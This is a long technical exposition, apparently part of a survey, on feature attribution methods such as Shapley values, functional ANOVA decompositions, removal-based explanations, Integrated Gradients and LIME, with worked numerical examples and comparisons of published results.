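If a model with three features consists only of a three-way interaction with value 12 at the input, its 1-Shapley values are 4 for each feature. Its 2-Shapley values are 6 for each of the three pairs and −2 for each feature. Its 3-Shapley values are 12 for the triple and 0 for everything else. All three explanations add up to 12, but only the 3-Shapley values show that no feature has a main effect.

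If a model is additive of order n, its n-Shapley values recover its parts exactly, apart from constants. This holds for interventional SHAP, which fills in removed features from the data without regard to the known ones. It also holds for observational SHAP, which averages only over cases that match the known values, provided the features are independent. Ordinary interventional SHAP scores therefore describe a model without interactions exactly, apart from constants, even if the model is highly nonlinear and its features are correlated. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on an additive model that predicts whether a person's commute exceeds 20 minutes. The scores from a standard KernelSHAP package lay almost exactly on the model's own curve for the feature they plotted.

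Their other experiments, from 2022, measured how much interaction there is in four ordinary kinds of classifier, trained on four small datasets with at most ten features. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases, contained a lot of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the additive model. On the more complex datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the additive one. Some interaction therefore seems to help, but these classifiers often contained more than was needed for accuracy.

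High-order interactions are also hard to measure. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction among k features. Using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples for each value of v, they measured a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one. For one prediction of the nearest-neighbour commuting model, the largest main effect was 0.236 with 500 samples and 0.251 with all 133,549, while one pairwise interaction fell from 0.015 to 0.003.

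### Partial dependence and removing a feature

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes as one feature is set to different values for every case in the data. It describes the whole model, while a SHAP score describes one prediction. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, found a constraint that produces both. For any set S of features, the parts of the model that involve any feature in S must add up to zero when averaged over the joint distribution of the features in S, with the other features held fixed.

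Exactly one decomposition satisfies this constraint. Its main effect for each feature is the feature's partial dependence plot minus the constant, and splitting each interaction equally among its features gives the interventional SHAP values. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, Hiabu and colleagues found that whether a day was a working day had no main effect but interacted strongly with the hour, since working days had more rentals in the morning and fewer around noon and at night.

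The constraint also makes it possible to remove a feature from a finished model. For instance, averaging over sex leaves only the parts that do not involve sex, so deleting the parts that do has the same effect. Hiabu and colleagues tried this on simulated salaries. Men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30, each weekly hour added 1 unit of salary, and men received 20 extra units for being men. The expected gap was therefore 30 units, 10 of which came from working hours.

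| Model | Gap in simulated salaries | Gap in census data |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 29.79 | 0.13 |
| Retrained without sex | 29.79 | 0.07 |
| Parts involving sex deleted | 10.57 | 0.05 |

The gaps are median differences between predictions for men and women. Retraining without sex did not help in the simulation, because the new model could infer sex from working hours. Deleting the parts removed nearly all of the 20 units of direct discrimination and kept the difference due to hours. However, this interpretation assumes that sex influences working hours and that both influence pay. That is true by design in the simulation, but Hiabu and colleagues do not know the causal structure of the census data. Computing all the parts is practical only for models built from low-dimensional pieces, such as ensembles of shallow trees.

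### What one number per feature hides

The function g(x₁, x₂) = 6·x₁ + 4·x₂ has the same SHAP scores as the example function, (6, 8), and both functions give 14 at (1, 2) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). But g has main effects of 6 and 8 and no interaction. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output of g by 6 and the output of the example function by 12. A user who sees only the scores cannot tell which of the two models produced them.

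A score of zero can be just as uninformative. Hiabu and colleagues use the function x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. At (1, −0.7), the interventional SHAP score of x₁ is 0 because its main effect of 0.4 and its half-share of the interaction, −0.4, cancel out. Changing x₁ would still change the model's output.

Averaging over many predictions does not separate main effects from interactions either. For the function x₁ + x₃ + x₂·x₃ − 2·x₂·x₃·x₄, x₁ and x₃ are equally important by average absolute SHAP score, although x₁ acts alone and x₃ appears in all the other terms. Hiabu and colleagues suggest reporting the average size of each main effect and interaction separately.

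### Dependent features

Features in real data are rarely independent. The Möbius transform still yields a decomposition when they are dependent, but with conditional averages it no longer isolates interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg give the example of the function x₁ + x₂, where the features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional averages give main effects of (1 + ρ)·x₁ and (1 + ρ)·x₂, because each feature carries information about the other. These main effects add up to the output plus ρ·(x₁ + x₂), so the decomposition includes an interaction of −ρ·(x₁ + x₂) to cancel the extra term, even though the function contains no interaction.

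Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 extended functional ANOVA to dependent features with a different constraint, hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each part to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. An interaction then contains only what functions of fewer features cannot explain. For x₁ + x₂, the parts are x₁ and x₂.

The three approaches give different results for the function x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂ at (1, −0.7). The values in the table are for jointly normal features with a correlation of 0.3.

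| Constraint or value function | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiabu and colleagues' constraint | 0.40 | −1.30 | −0.80 | 0.00 | −1.70 |
| Conditional averages | 1.30 | −1.22 | −1.78 | 0.41 | −2.11 |
| Hierarchical orthogonality | 1.00 | −0.98 | −1.72 | 0.14 | −1.84 |

In every row, the parts add up to the prediction (−1.1) minus the average output (0.6). Whether x₁ raised the output or had no net effect depends on the row, because the rows account for the correlation between the features differently.

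According to *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026), partial dependence plots, permutation importance and interventional SHAP are based on the marginal decomposition in the first row. Observational SHAP is based on the conditional decomposition.

Hierarchical orthogonality has been the hardest of the three to use because there was no general formula for its parts. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) estimates these parts for tree ensembles from a data sample. In its experiments, the parts implied by TreeSHAP, the usual version of SHAP for trees, were close to this decomposition but noisier, and they sometimes mixed main effects with interactions.

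### An exact decomposition for categorical inputs

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, March 2026) gives an explicit solution for features that take a limited number of categories. Each part of the decomposition is a weighted sum of simple functions. A simple function equals 1 or −1 divided by the combination's probability for certain combinations of categories, and 0 for the rest. Averaging over the data multiplies each value by that probability, which cancels the division, and the 1s and −1s then cancel each other. An interaction is therefore uncorrelated with functions of fewer features. The weights come from solving a system of linear equations.

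The solution is unique if every combination of categories can occur. Otherwise there may be many. For example, if two features always have the same value, one can credit the whole effect to either. Ferrere and colleagues therefore add main effects first and interactions only when needed. Their construction does not always keep hierarchical orthogonality when some combinations never occur, although they state that it does. In their own example, where three of four combinations occur, the interaction function averages −1 instead of 0.

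In their experiments, the role of interactions varied greatly between problems. On a mushroom dataset with 22 features, main effects alone reproduced the model's output almost perfectly. However, the dataset contains only 8,124 of about 10¹⁴ possible combinations of feature values, so this result is weak evidence of how the model would behave on the others. Main effects explained 45% of the variance for a model of the game Connect-4 and 36% for a model of the video game Dota 2. They explained only 0.3% for a model that classifies poker hands, as expected, because the value of a hand depends on how its cards combine. Nearly all of a Shapley value for that model therefore consists of shares of interactions.

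In a May 2026 follow-up, *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues cover continuous features by replacing the 1s and −1s with polynomials and dividing by the probability density instead. The density must stay above some positive minimum throughout a box-shaped region, which rules out features that determine one another. They tested the method on six common tabular datasets, with a boosted tree model and a neural network for each. Main effects and pairwise interactions explained between 85% and 99% of the variance in the output of these twelve models, and main effects alone reached that range for five of them.

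For models like these, a short list of main effects and pairwise interactions could replace the single score per feature with little loss of accuracy. But these percentages are averages over a dataset. A model can be nearly additive for most applicants and still reject one because of an interaction the list omits.

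## How removing features and sharing interactions separate the methods

Most attribution methods combine main effects and interactions into one score per feature, and the score depends on two choices. The first is how the method fills in the features it treats as unknown, which determines the main effects and interactions. The second is how much of each interaction a feature's score includes. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) arranges most of the common methods in a grid, with the first choice as the rows and the second as the columns.

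### Three ways to remove a feature

A trained model needs a value for every input, so removing a feature means putting something else in its place. There are three usual options:

- Baseline removal sets each missing feature to a fixed value, such as its average.
- Marginal removal, as in interventional SHAP, draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones.
- Conditional removal, as in observational SHAP, uses only cases that match the known values.

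Suppose a lender removes length of employment from a 22-year-old applicant's record. Marginal removal would run the model on some records that combine an age of 22 with thirty years of employment, while conditional removal would not.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that marginal removal is the same as baseline removal with the average as baseline when the model is linear, and the same as conditional removal when the features are independent. But a nonlinear main effect is enough to make baseline and marginal removal differ. Take the model 2x₁ + x₂² + x₃³, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. With a baseline of 0, x₂ = 1 contributes 1 to the output, but under marginal removal it contributes 0 because the average of x₂² is also 1.

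### Pure, partial and full effects

The pure effect of a feature is its main effect without any share of the interactions, which is the change in output when that feature becomes known while all others are missing, v({i}) − v(∅). The full effect is the drop in output when only that feature goes missing, which equals its main effect plus every interaction it takes part in, counted in full. The partial effect is the Shapley value, which includes an equal share of each of those interactions.

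The example function is f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 6·x₁²·x₂. At (1, 2) with baseline (0, 0), its main effects are 0 and 2 and its interaction is 12. The pure effects are therefore (0, 2), the partial effects are (6, 8) and the full effects are (12, 14). The partial effects are the SHAP scores found earlier, and the full effects are the occlusion scores.

The other two kinds of removal require data. Suppose that (0, 0) and (1, 2) each make up 40% of cases, and (0, 2) and (1, 0) each make up 10%, so the features usually rise and fall together. This gives the rest of the grid:

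| Removal | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (0, 2) | (6, 8) | (12, 14) |
| Marginal | (1.2, 2.2) | (3.6, 4.6) | (6, 7) |
| Conditional | (5.4, 5.8) | (3.9, 4.3) | (2.4, 2.8) |

In the first two rows, the scores grow from left to right because the interaction is positive (12 and 4.8). In the last row, they shrink because the interaction is −3. Either feature alone is a good clue to the other, so v is already high when only one is known, and the negative interaction corrects for counting the same information twice.

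Feature x₂ ranks first in all nine cells. With only two features, moving along a row can't change the ranking, because both features receive the same amount of the single interaction. The ranking can change when there are three features. For example, the function 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, has pure effects of (3, 2, 0) and full effects of (3, 5, 3), so x₁ would rank first in the first column and x₂ would rank first in the last.

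Many familiar methods fit into the grid. A partial dependence plot, with the average output subtracted, shows pure effects under marginal removal. Both forms of SHAP give partial effects. The grid also covers measures of a whole model if v(S) is the model's accuracy, or the variance of its output, when only the features in S are known. Permutation importance, the loss of accuracy after shuffling one feature's values across the data, is then a full effect under marginal removal.

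The amount of computation differs as well. A pure or full effect needs only two values of v, while an exact partial effect needs 2^d values for d features. Each value takes one run of the model under baseline removal, but Fumagalli and colleagues averaged over 512 runs per value for the other two kinds of removal.

### Where Integrated Gradients fits

Integrated Gradients gives (8, 6) on the example function, a result that appears in none of the nine cells. Fumagalli and colleagues classify the method as a partial effect with baseline removal, the same cell as SHAP. This is partly justified, because both methods divide each interaction completely among its features. But they rank different features first, so the grid is too coarse to explain why.

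In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) expand the model in a Taylor series around the baseline. Each term is a constant times powers of the features' differences from their baseline values, such as (x₁ − x′₁)²·(x₂ − x′₂). They call a term that involves several features a Taylor interaction. All the terms that involve exactly the same features sum to the ordinary interaction of those features under baseline removal.

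SHAP can be computed from these totals alone. Integrated Gradients divides each product separately among its features, in proportion to their powers. On the straight path from the baseline, every feature's distance from its baseline value is multiplied by α, so a product with total power K is multiplied by α^K. Averaging the slope for feature i along the path and multiplying by the distance that feature travels gives it κᵢ/K of the product, where κᵢ is its power. The example function is a sum of such products, so this rule gives the earlier split of 8 to 4, and adding the main effect of 2 gives the scores (8, 6). If every feature in an interaction has a power of one, the shares are equal and Integrated Gradients gives the same result as SHAP.

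Taylor interactions also explain gradient times input. Fumagalli and colleagues show that it multiplies each product by the feature's power in it, which they describe as "more than full". In the example, x₁ gets twice the interaction, or 24, and x₂ gets its main effect plus the interaction, or 14, as computed earlier. Deng and colleagues instead describe the method as using only the first-order term of the expansion. Around the baseline (0, 0), that term would give (0, 2), so their description is correct only for linear models.

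Deng and colleagues judge the methods by three principles. A method should cover nearly all of the expansion, credit no feature for an interaction it has no part in, and divide each effect completely. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and four related methods satisfy all three. Occlusion fails the third because it credits every member of an interaction with the whole of it, but this is a defect only if the scores are meant to add up to the prediction. If a user asks how far the output would fall without x₁, the answer is 12, whatever the score for x₂. The principles also don't determine whether (8, 6) or (6, 8) is better. Deng and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on the task, and that equal shares may suit images better because Integrated Gradients tends to give bright pixels higher scores.

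Deng and colleagues' theorems require a smooth model. Networks with ReLU units have no Taylor series, so the theory applies to smooth approximations of them. Deng and colleagues tested seven of the methods on a small network for handwritten digits. They predicted each method's scores using only first- and second-order Taylor terms, and found average errors below 3% relative to the actual scores. The baseline was the input plus random noise, so the result may not carry over to distant baselines such as a black image.

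### A linear model with correlated features

A linear model has no interactions, so under baseline or marginal removal the pure, partial and full effects are all equal. Conditional removal changes this when the features are correlated, as the earlier example of x₁ + x₂ showed. Fumagalli and colleagues give the general result for β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and normally distributed features with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂. When only x₁ is known, the best guess for x₂ is

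μ₂ + (σ₁₂ / σ₁²) · (x₁ − μ₁)

The main effect of x₁ is therefore

β₁ · (x₁ − μ₁) + β₂ · (σ₁₂ / σ₁²) · (x₁ − μ₁)

The first term is the effect of x₁ on the model's output. The second is the effect of x₂, credited to x₁ because x₁ helps to predict x₂.

For example, the model 3x₁ + x₂, whose features have means of 0, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, outputs 4 at (1, 1). Under marginal removal, the scores are (3, 1), the same as the coefficients. Under conditional removal, knowing x₁ = 1 raises the expected output to 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, and knowing x₂ = 1 raises it to 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. These pure effects add up to 6, 2 more than the output, so the decomposition includes an interaction of −2. The partial effects are (2.5, 1.5) and the full effects are (1.5, 0.5).

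If we drop x₂ from the model, leaving 3x₁, the pure effect of x₂ is still 1.5 and its partial effect is 0.75, although the model never uses it. Its full effect is 0, because x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is known. Under conditional removal, a feature that the model ignores always has a full effect of zero.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Researchers disagree about whether a feature the model doesn't use should ever receive credit. Gevaert and Saeys call this the indirect influence debate and think the answer depends on what the explanation is for.

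One side wants an explanation to describe the model. If a lender has to state which facts its model relied on, crediting a fact that the model never received would be false. Baseline and marginal removal avoid this error, but they run the model on combinations of values that rarely or never occur, such as the 22-year-old with thirty years of employment. Training gave the model little or no information about such cases, so the scores are computed partly from outputs that may be arbitrary.

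The other side wants an explanation to describe what the features reveal about the prediction in the population the model serves. Conditional removal evaluates the model on realistic cases and can also expose proxies. For example, if a model uses postcode but not ethnicity, and the two are correlated, a non-zero score for ethnicity is a useful warning. But the score doesn't show whether the model uses the feature itself or only a correlate, and the conditional distributions are hard to estimate when there are many features.

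Gevaert and Saeys make the first position precise. They call a decomposition minimal if it contains no interaction that some other decomposition of the same function could avoid. All three kinds of removal give linear decompositions, meaning that the decomposition of a sum of functions is the sum of their decompositions. A linear decomposition is minimal exactly when removing a feature the function doesn't use, along with any others, has the same effect as removing only the others. Baseline and marginal removal meet this condition, but conditional removal can violate it. An example is the function f = x₁ when x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and both average zero. Removing x₁ alone doesn't change the output, because x₂ still predicts x₁ exactly, but removing both leaves only the average. The decomposition then includes an avoidable interaction of −x₁.

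Full effects under conditional removal use realistic cases and never credit an unused feature. In the same example, however, they also give x₁ a score of zero, because its copy replaces it perfectly. The explanation then credits no feature, even though the output depends entirely on x₁.

### What happens as the correlation rises

Fumagalli and colleagues tested this on simulated data with four features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The target was 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₂·x₃ with a little noise, so x₄ was irrelevant. They set the correlation between every pair of features to 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and explained the output at (1, 1, 1, 1) for a regression model that had learned the formula almost perfectly. The effects under conditional removal, calculated here from the formula itself, are as follows:

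| Correlation | Pure effects of x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Full effects of x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 4, 4, 3, 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 1, 1, 0.75, 0 |
| 0.9 | 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 6.4 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.11, 0 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the pure effects hardly distinguish the irrelevant feature from the three that determine the output. The full effects do distinguish it, but they are all close to zero because any three features almost determine the fourth.

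The correlation did not influence the effects under baseline removal, but it did under marginal removal, even though marginal removal ignores the link between known and missing features. The pure effect of x₃ is then 2 plus the correlation, so it rises from 2 to 2.9 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. This happens because marginal removal draws x₁ and x₂ together from the same case when both are missing, and the average of x₁·x₂ depends on their correlation.

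For independent features, a gap between the pure and full effects is a sign of interactions and takes little computation to find. When features are correlated, the gap is hard to interpret under conditional removal because correlation alone can produce it.

### Housing prices and a film review

Fumagalli and colleagues trained a boosted tree model on California housing prices and used marginal removal to measure how much each feature contributed to the variance of the model's predictions. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude, so a user who looked only at pure effects would have concluded that income hardly mattered.

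Latitude and longitude had strong pure effects and a negative interaction, which Fumagalli and colleagues interpret as redundancy. A variance can't be negative, so the minus sign must come from covariances between the parts of the decomposition, which arise from how the two coordinates vary together in the data. When Fumagalli and colleagues measured the accuracy of a neural network on the same data, the interaction was strongly positive and both pure effects were negative. Knowing only one coordinate made the predictions worse than knowing neither, because marginal removal paired it with values of the other from elsewhere in the state. Whether the coordinates look redundant or complementary therefore seems to depend on what v measures, although the two experiments also used different models.

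The other example is a sentence from a film review, "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model was a version of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, trained to score film reviews from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). It scored the sentence 0.81, and 0.54 when a mask token replaced every word. The word "but" had a negative pure effect, because it lowered the score on its own. Its partial effect was positive, because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable", as one would expect of a word that reverses the meaning of what came before. Two standard methods would thus give "but" scores of opposite sign, each correct for the quantity it measures.

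### Wider frameworks for removal

The grid refines an older and broader scheme from *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020), which described 26 methods by three choices: how a method removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The behaviour may be a single prediction or the model's accuracy on a dataset, and a feature can matter greatly for one and little for the other. The summary need not be a score. For example, Meaningful Perturbations, one of the 26 methods, searches for a small part of an image whose removal changes the output.

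Gevaert and Saeys keep the three choices but require a numerical score, which allows them to prove more. In their definition, the score of a feature is a weighted sum

Σ α(T) · Φ(f_T)(x)

over all sets T of features. Here f_T is the model after the removal of T, and Φ selects the behaviour to explain. The weights α(T) can differ between features but not between models or inputs. Occlusion, for example, has a weight of 1 for removing nothing, −1 for removing the feature in question and 0 for everything else.

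They then show that choosing how to remove features is the same as choosing a decomposition. Any removal rule yields what they call the canonical additive decomposition, in which the part that belongs to a set S is what remains after removing all features outside S and subtracting the parts that belong to smaller subsets of S. Conversely, every additive decomposition arises in this way from some removal rule. This extends the correspondence that Bordt and von Luxburg proved for Shapley values to methods that do not use Shapley values.

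From this they conclude that, under mild conditions, every removal-based attribution is an index from cooperative game theory, applied to a game that the decomposition defines. This includes methods such as occlusion, whose inventors had no such game in mind. The result also allows ways of sharing interactions that the grid lacks. The Banzhaf value, first used to measure voting power, averages a feature's gain over all sets of the other features, weighting each set equally. It gives each member of a three-way interaction a quarter of the interaction's effect, where SHAP gives a third, so its scores do not add up to the prediction.

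The conclusion is less restrictive than it sounds, because the broadest class of index that Gevaert and Saeys consider only has to be linear. One of their examples, a method that gives every feature a score of 1 whatever the model, also meets their definition. So the fact that a method is a game-theoretic index is not a reason to use it. Its important properties depend on its removal rule and weights.

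### Explanations outside the frameworks

Counterfactual explanations fall outside both the grid and Gevaert and Saeys's definition. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would reverse the decision, such as an income of 45,000 dollars instead of 40,000. Finding one requires trying new feature values. A value function contains only the outputs when each feature is either known or removed, so it does not include the model's output at 45,000.

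LIME fits these frameworks only in part. Covert includes it among the 26 methods, but Fumagalli and colleagues consider it only partly covered because it weights altered inputs by their distance from the original. Gevaert and Saeys prove that a version for tabular data meets their definition if it replaces features with baseline values and fits an ordinary linear model to the results. The coefficients of such a fit are weighted sums of the original model's outputs, as the definition requires. A penalty that sets small coefficients to zero would break this linearity, and so would features that vary from case to case. The proof therefore does not extend to images, because LIME divides each image into its own set of segments. Versions that shift features by small random amounts do not remove anything, so no value function describes them. They are easier to understand as surrogates, which are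 simple models fitted to the original model in a chosen neighbourhood.

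## Attributions as local approximations over different neighbourhoods

LIME fits a linear model to a more complicated one and reports the coefficients. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that seven other methods, including KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, amount to much the same procedure. Their scores differ because they fit the linear model on different altered copies of the input or measure the quality of the fit differently.

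### Four choices

A local function approximation of a model f at an input x requires four choices:

- The class of interpretable models. All eight methods use linear models, with one weight per feature.
- The neighbourhood, which is a distribution of random noise ξ.
- The operation that combines x and ξ into an altered input, either addition or multiplication.
- The loss ℓ, which measures how far the interpretable model g is from f at the altered input.

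The explanation is the model in the class with the smallest average loss over the neighbourhood:

g* = argmin E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

The weights of g are the attribution. Han and colleagues call a loss valid if its average is zero exactly when f and g agree on every altered input. They use squared error, which compares the outputs of f and g, and gradient matching, which compares their slopes and so is unaffected by a constant difference between them.

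The table shows the choices behind each method for a baseline of zeros. C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features, without weights or a penalty term. The last column gives the scores for the example function, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 6·x₁²·x₂, at (1, 2).

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x + ξ, with normal noise of width σ | Squared error | (24, 13) for σ = 1 |
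| SmoothGrad | x + ξ, with normal noise of width σ | Gradient matching | (24, 13) for σ = 1 |
| Gradient | The same, as σ shrinks to 0 | Gradient matching | (24, 7) |
| Integrated Gradients | ξ·x, with ξ uniform between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | (8, 6) |
| Gradient times input | ξ·x, with ξ uniform between a and 1, as a approaches 1 | Gradient matching | (24, 14) |
| LIME | Each feature kept or set to 0, with more weight near x | Squared error | (6, 8) to (12, 14) |
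| KernelSHAP | Each feature kept or set to 0, with Shapley weights | Squared error | (6, 8) |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to 0 | Squared error on the drop in output | (12, 14) |

### Fitting slopes

A linear model's gradient is its weight vector w at every point, so with additive noise ξ the gradient-matching loss is the average of ‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖². The mean minimises average squared distance, so the best w is the average gradient of f over the neighbourhood, which is how SmoothGrad is defined.

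The slopes of the example function are 12·x₁·x₂ and 1 + 6·x₁². With independent unit noise around (1, 2), the average of x₁·x₂ is still 2, so the first slope averages 24. The average of x₁² is 1 + 1 = 2, because the noise adds its variance, so the second slope averages 13. For noise of width σ, the scores are (24, 7 + 6σ²), which approach the plain gradient, (24, 7), as σ shrinks. Once σ exceeds about 1.7, x₂ scores higher than x₁, so two SmoothGrad users can name different top features because they chose different widths.

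For Integrated Gradients, the noise multiplies the input. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to a feature's multiplier is the feature's value times the ordinary slope. The best weight is the average of this product along the line from the baseline to the input. This is the formula for Integrated Gradients, and it gives the earlier scores of (8, 6) on the example. If the multiplier only takes values close to 1, the result is gradient times input.

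To give Integrated Gradients, the multiplier has to be the same for all features. Han and colleagues use a single multiplier in their main table, but in their appendix they draw a separate one for each feature, which spreads the altered inputs over a rectangle instead of a line. The scores on the example would then be (6, 6), which add up to 12 instead of the 14 that Integrated Gradients requires.

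The loss can matter as much as the neighbourhood. Suppose we keep the line from the baseline to the input but fit outputs instead of slopes. Both features have the same multiplier ξ, so the linear model's output is (w₁ + w₂)·ξ. The best fit has w₁ + w₂ = 9.2, and every way of dividing 9.2 between the two features fits equally well. Integrated Gradients can divide the credit only because gradient matching also uses the slopes in directions that leave the line.

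### Fitting outputs

C-LIME and SmoothGrad have different losses but the same scores in the table. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved this equivalence in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. If a is a random input drawn from a normal distribution around x with covariance matrix Σ, both methods return

Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a))

For independent noise of width σ, the score of feature i is the covariance of aᵢ and f(a), divided by σ². C-LIME returns this score because it is the usual formula for a regression coefficient. SmoothGrad returns the same score because, by Stein's lemma, the covariance under normal noise equals σ² times the average slope. In the example with unit noise, the covariances are 24 and 13.

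A user who can only query a model's outputs can therefore estimate the same scores as one who has access to its gradients. The two methods agree on average over the noise, but their estimates from finite samples differ. SmoothGrad needed fewer samples to converge in the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues. Stein's lemma also requires a sufficiently smooth model. On a decision tree, SmoothGrad gives every feature a score of zero, while C-LIME's scores still reflect the jumps in the tree's output.

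KernelSHAP fits a linear model to copies of the input in which each feature keeps its value or takes its baseline value. A copy that keeps k of the d features has the weight

(d − 1) / ( C(d, k) · k · (d − k) )

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The denominator is zero when k is 0 or d, so the weight is infinite and the fit must be exact at the baseline and at the input. On the example, this forces w₁ + w₂ = 14. The other two copies have equal weights. The output is 0 with only x₁ kept and 2 with only x₂ kept, so the regression minimises w₁² + (w₂ − 2)² among weights that add up to 14. The solution is (6, 8), which misses both outputs by 6. Without the infinite weight at the input, the fit would be (0, 2). Completeness thus comes from an added constraint, because no probability distribution has infinite weights.

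Occlusion fits the framework less well. The table in the paper pairs it with copies that keep a single feature and with ordinary squared error, which on the example would give (0, 2), the pure effects from the previous section. The proof in the appendix instead has g approximate the drop in output when one feature is missing, which gives the correct (12, 14). But this loss is zero even though g does not match f. With only x₁ kept, f is 0 and g is 12. The loss is therefore not valid by the definition Han and colleagues adopt, unless one treats the drop in output as the function to approximate.

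LIME's scores depend on how fast its weights fall with distance. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) prove that the usual weights have the same effect as keeping each feature independently with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), where σ is the width of the neighbourhood. If the linear model has an intercept and no penalty, the scores on the example are (12p, 2 + 12p). As the neighbourhood widens, p approaches ½ and the scores approach (6, 8), the same as KernelSHAP's. As it narrows, p approaches 1 and the scores approach (12, 14), the same as occlusion's. LIME's default for images is σ = 0.25, which puts p within about 10⁻⁷ of 1.

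LIME's image scores can be far from this limit because the software draws copies uniformly and applies the weights afterwards. With 20 features, only about 2 in 100,000 copies keep at least 19 of them, and the rest have almost no weight. The penalty term then dominates and shrinks the scores towards zero. Tan and colleagues instead draw copies with probability p directly, which gives the same explanation in the limit but needs far fewer samples.

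Narrowing this neighbourhood does not bring LIME's scores closer to the gradient, because even the nearest altered copy has one feature fully removed. *s-LIME* (2022) presents a variant whose altered copies can be arbitrarily close to the input, so its scores approach the gradient as the neighbourhood narrows.

Descriptions of LIME also differ in the neighbourhood they use. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) describes a version for tabular data that draws inputs around the mean of the dataset, whichever case is being explained, and then weights them by distance. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) describes LIME as drawing inputs around the case itself. Neither neighbourhood consists of the copies in the table above, in which each feature is either kept or removed.

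### The question behind each score

In plain words, the eight methods answer these questions:

- Gradient: how fast does the output change with this feature, for very small changes?
- SmoothGrad and C-LIME: how fast does it change on average, over inputs scattered around this one?
- Gradient times input: how much would the output fall if this feature went to zero and the slope stayed the same all the way?
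- Integrated Gradients: how much of the output builds up through this feature when all features grow from the baseline in proportion?
- Occlusion: how much does the output fall if only this feature goes to its baseline value?
- KernelSHAP: which scores add up to the prediction and otherwise come closest to the model's outputs with some features removed, under Shapley's weights?
- LIME: which scores best predict the output after removing features, mainly a few at a time?

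A borrower who wonders how a slightly higher income would change their score needs an answer to the first or second question, while someone who wants to know why their score differs from a reference applicant's needs an answer to one of the others.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A linear model can't match a non-linear one everywhere, and Han and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They define the distance between a model f and a class G of interpretable models as the smallest worst-case loss that any member of G can achieve over the whole input space:

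d(f, G) = min over g of ( max over all inputs of ℓ(f, g) )

By the theorem, if an explanation g* from G has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of x, there is another neighbourhood of x where the largest loss of g* is at least d(f, G). The theorem requires a valid loss, but it applies to any kind of model f, with continuous or discrete inputs.

The proof takes the input where g* has its largest loss. This loss is at least d(f, G), because d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case loss of any member of G. The second neighbourhood is the line from x to that input. The proof does not use the bound ε, so the result applies to both good and bad explanations.

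The gradient at (1, 2) defines a linear model, the tangent plane 14 + 24·(x₁ − 1) + 7·(x₂ − 2). It is exact at (1, 2) but predicts 14 − 24 − 14 = −24 at the origin, where the original model gives 0. The linear model implied by KernelSHAP, 6·x₁ + 4·x₂, is exact at both points but less accurate for small changes around (1, 2). If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1 with x₂ fixed at 2, the original model's output rises to 16.52. The tangent plane predicts 16.4, and KernelSHAP's linear model predicts 14.6.

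No other linear model avoids the problem. For any linear function, the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 2) have the same sum as the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 2). For the example function, the two sums are 14 and 2. A linear model's absolute errors at the four points must therefore add up to at least 12, so at least one of them is 3 or more. If these four points are the whole input space and the loss is the absolute error, d(f, G) is exactly 3. The largest error is 24 for the tangent and 6 for KernelSHAP's model.

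One objection is that the bad neighbourhood may not matter to anyone. The proof uses the worst input in the whole space, which for a lender might be an applicant with a negative age, and an explanation that fails only there is still good. The theorem alone therefore gives no reason to distrust an explanation within the neighbourhood its user chose. It also does not establish any failure for a linear model, where d(f, G) is 0.

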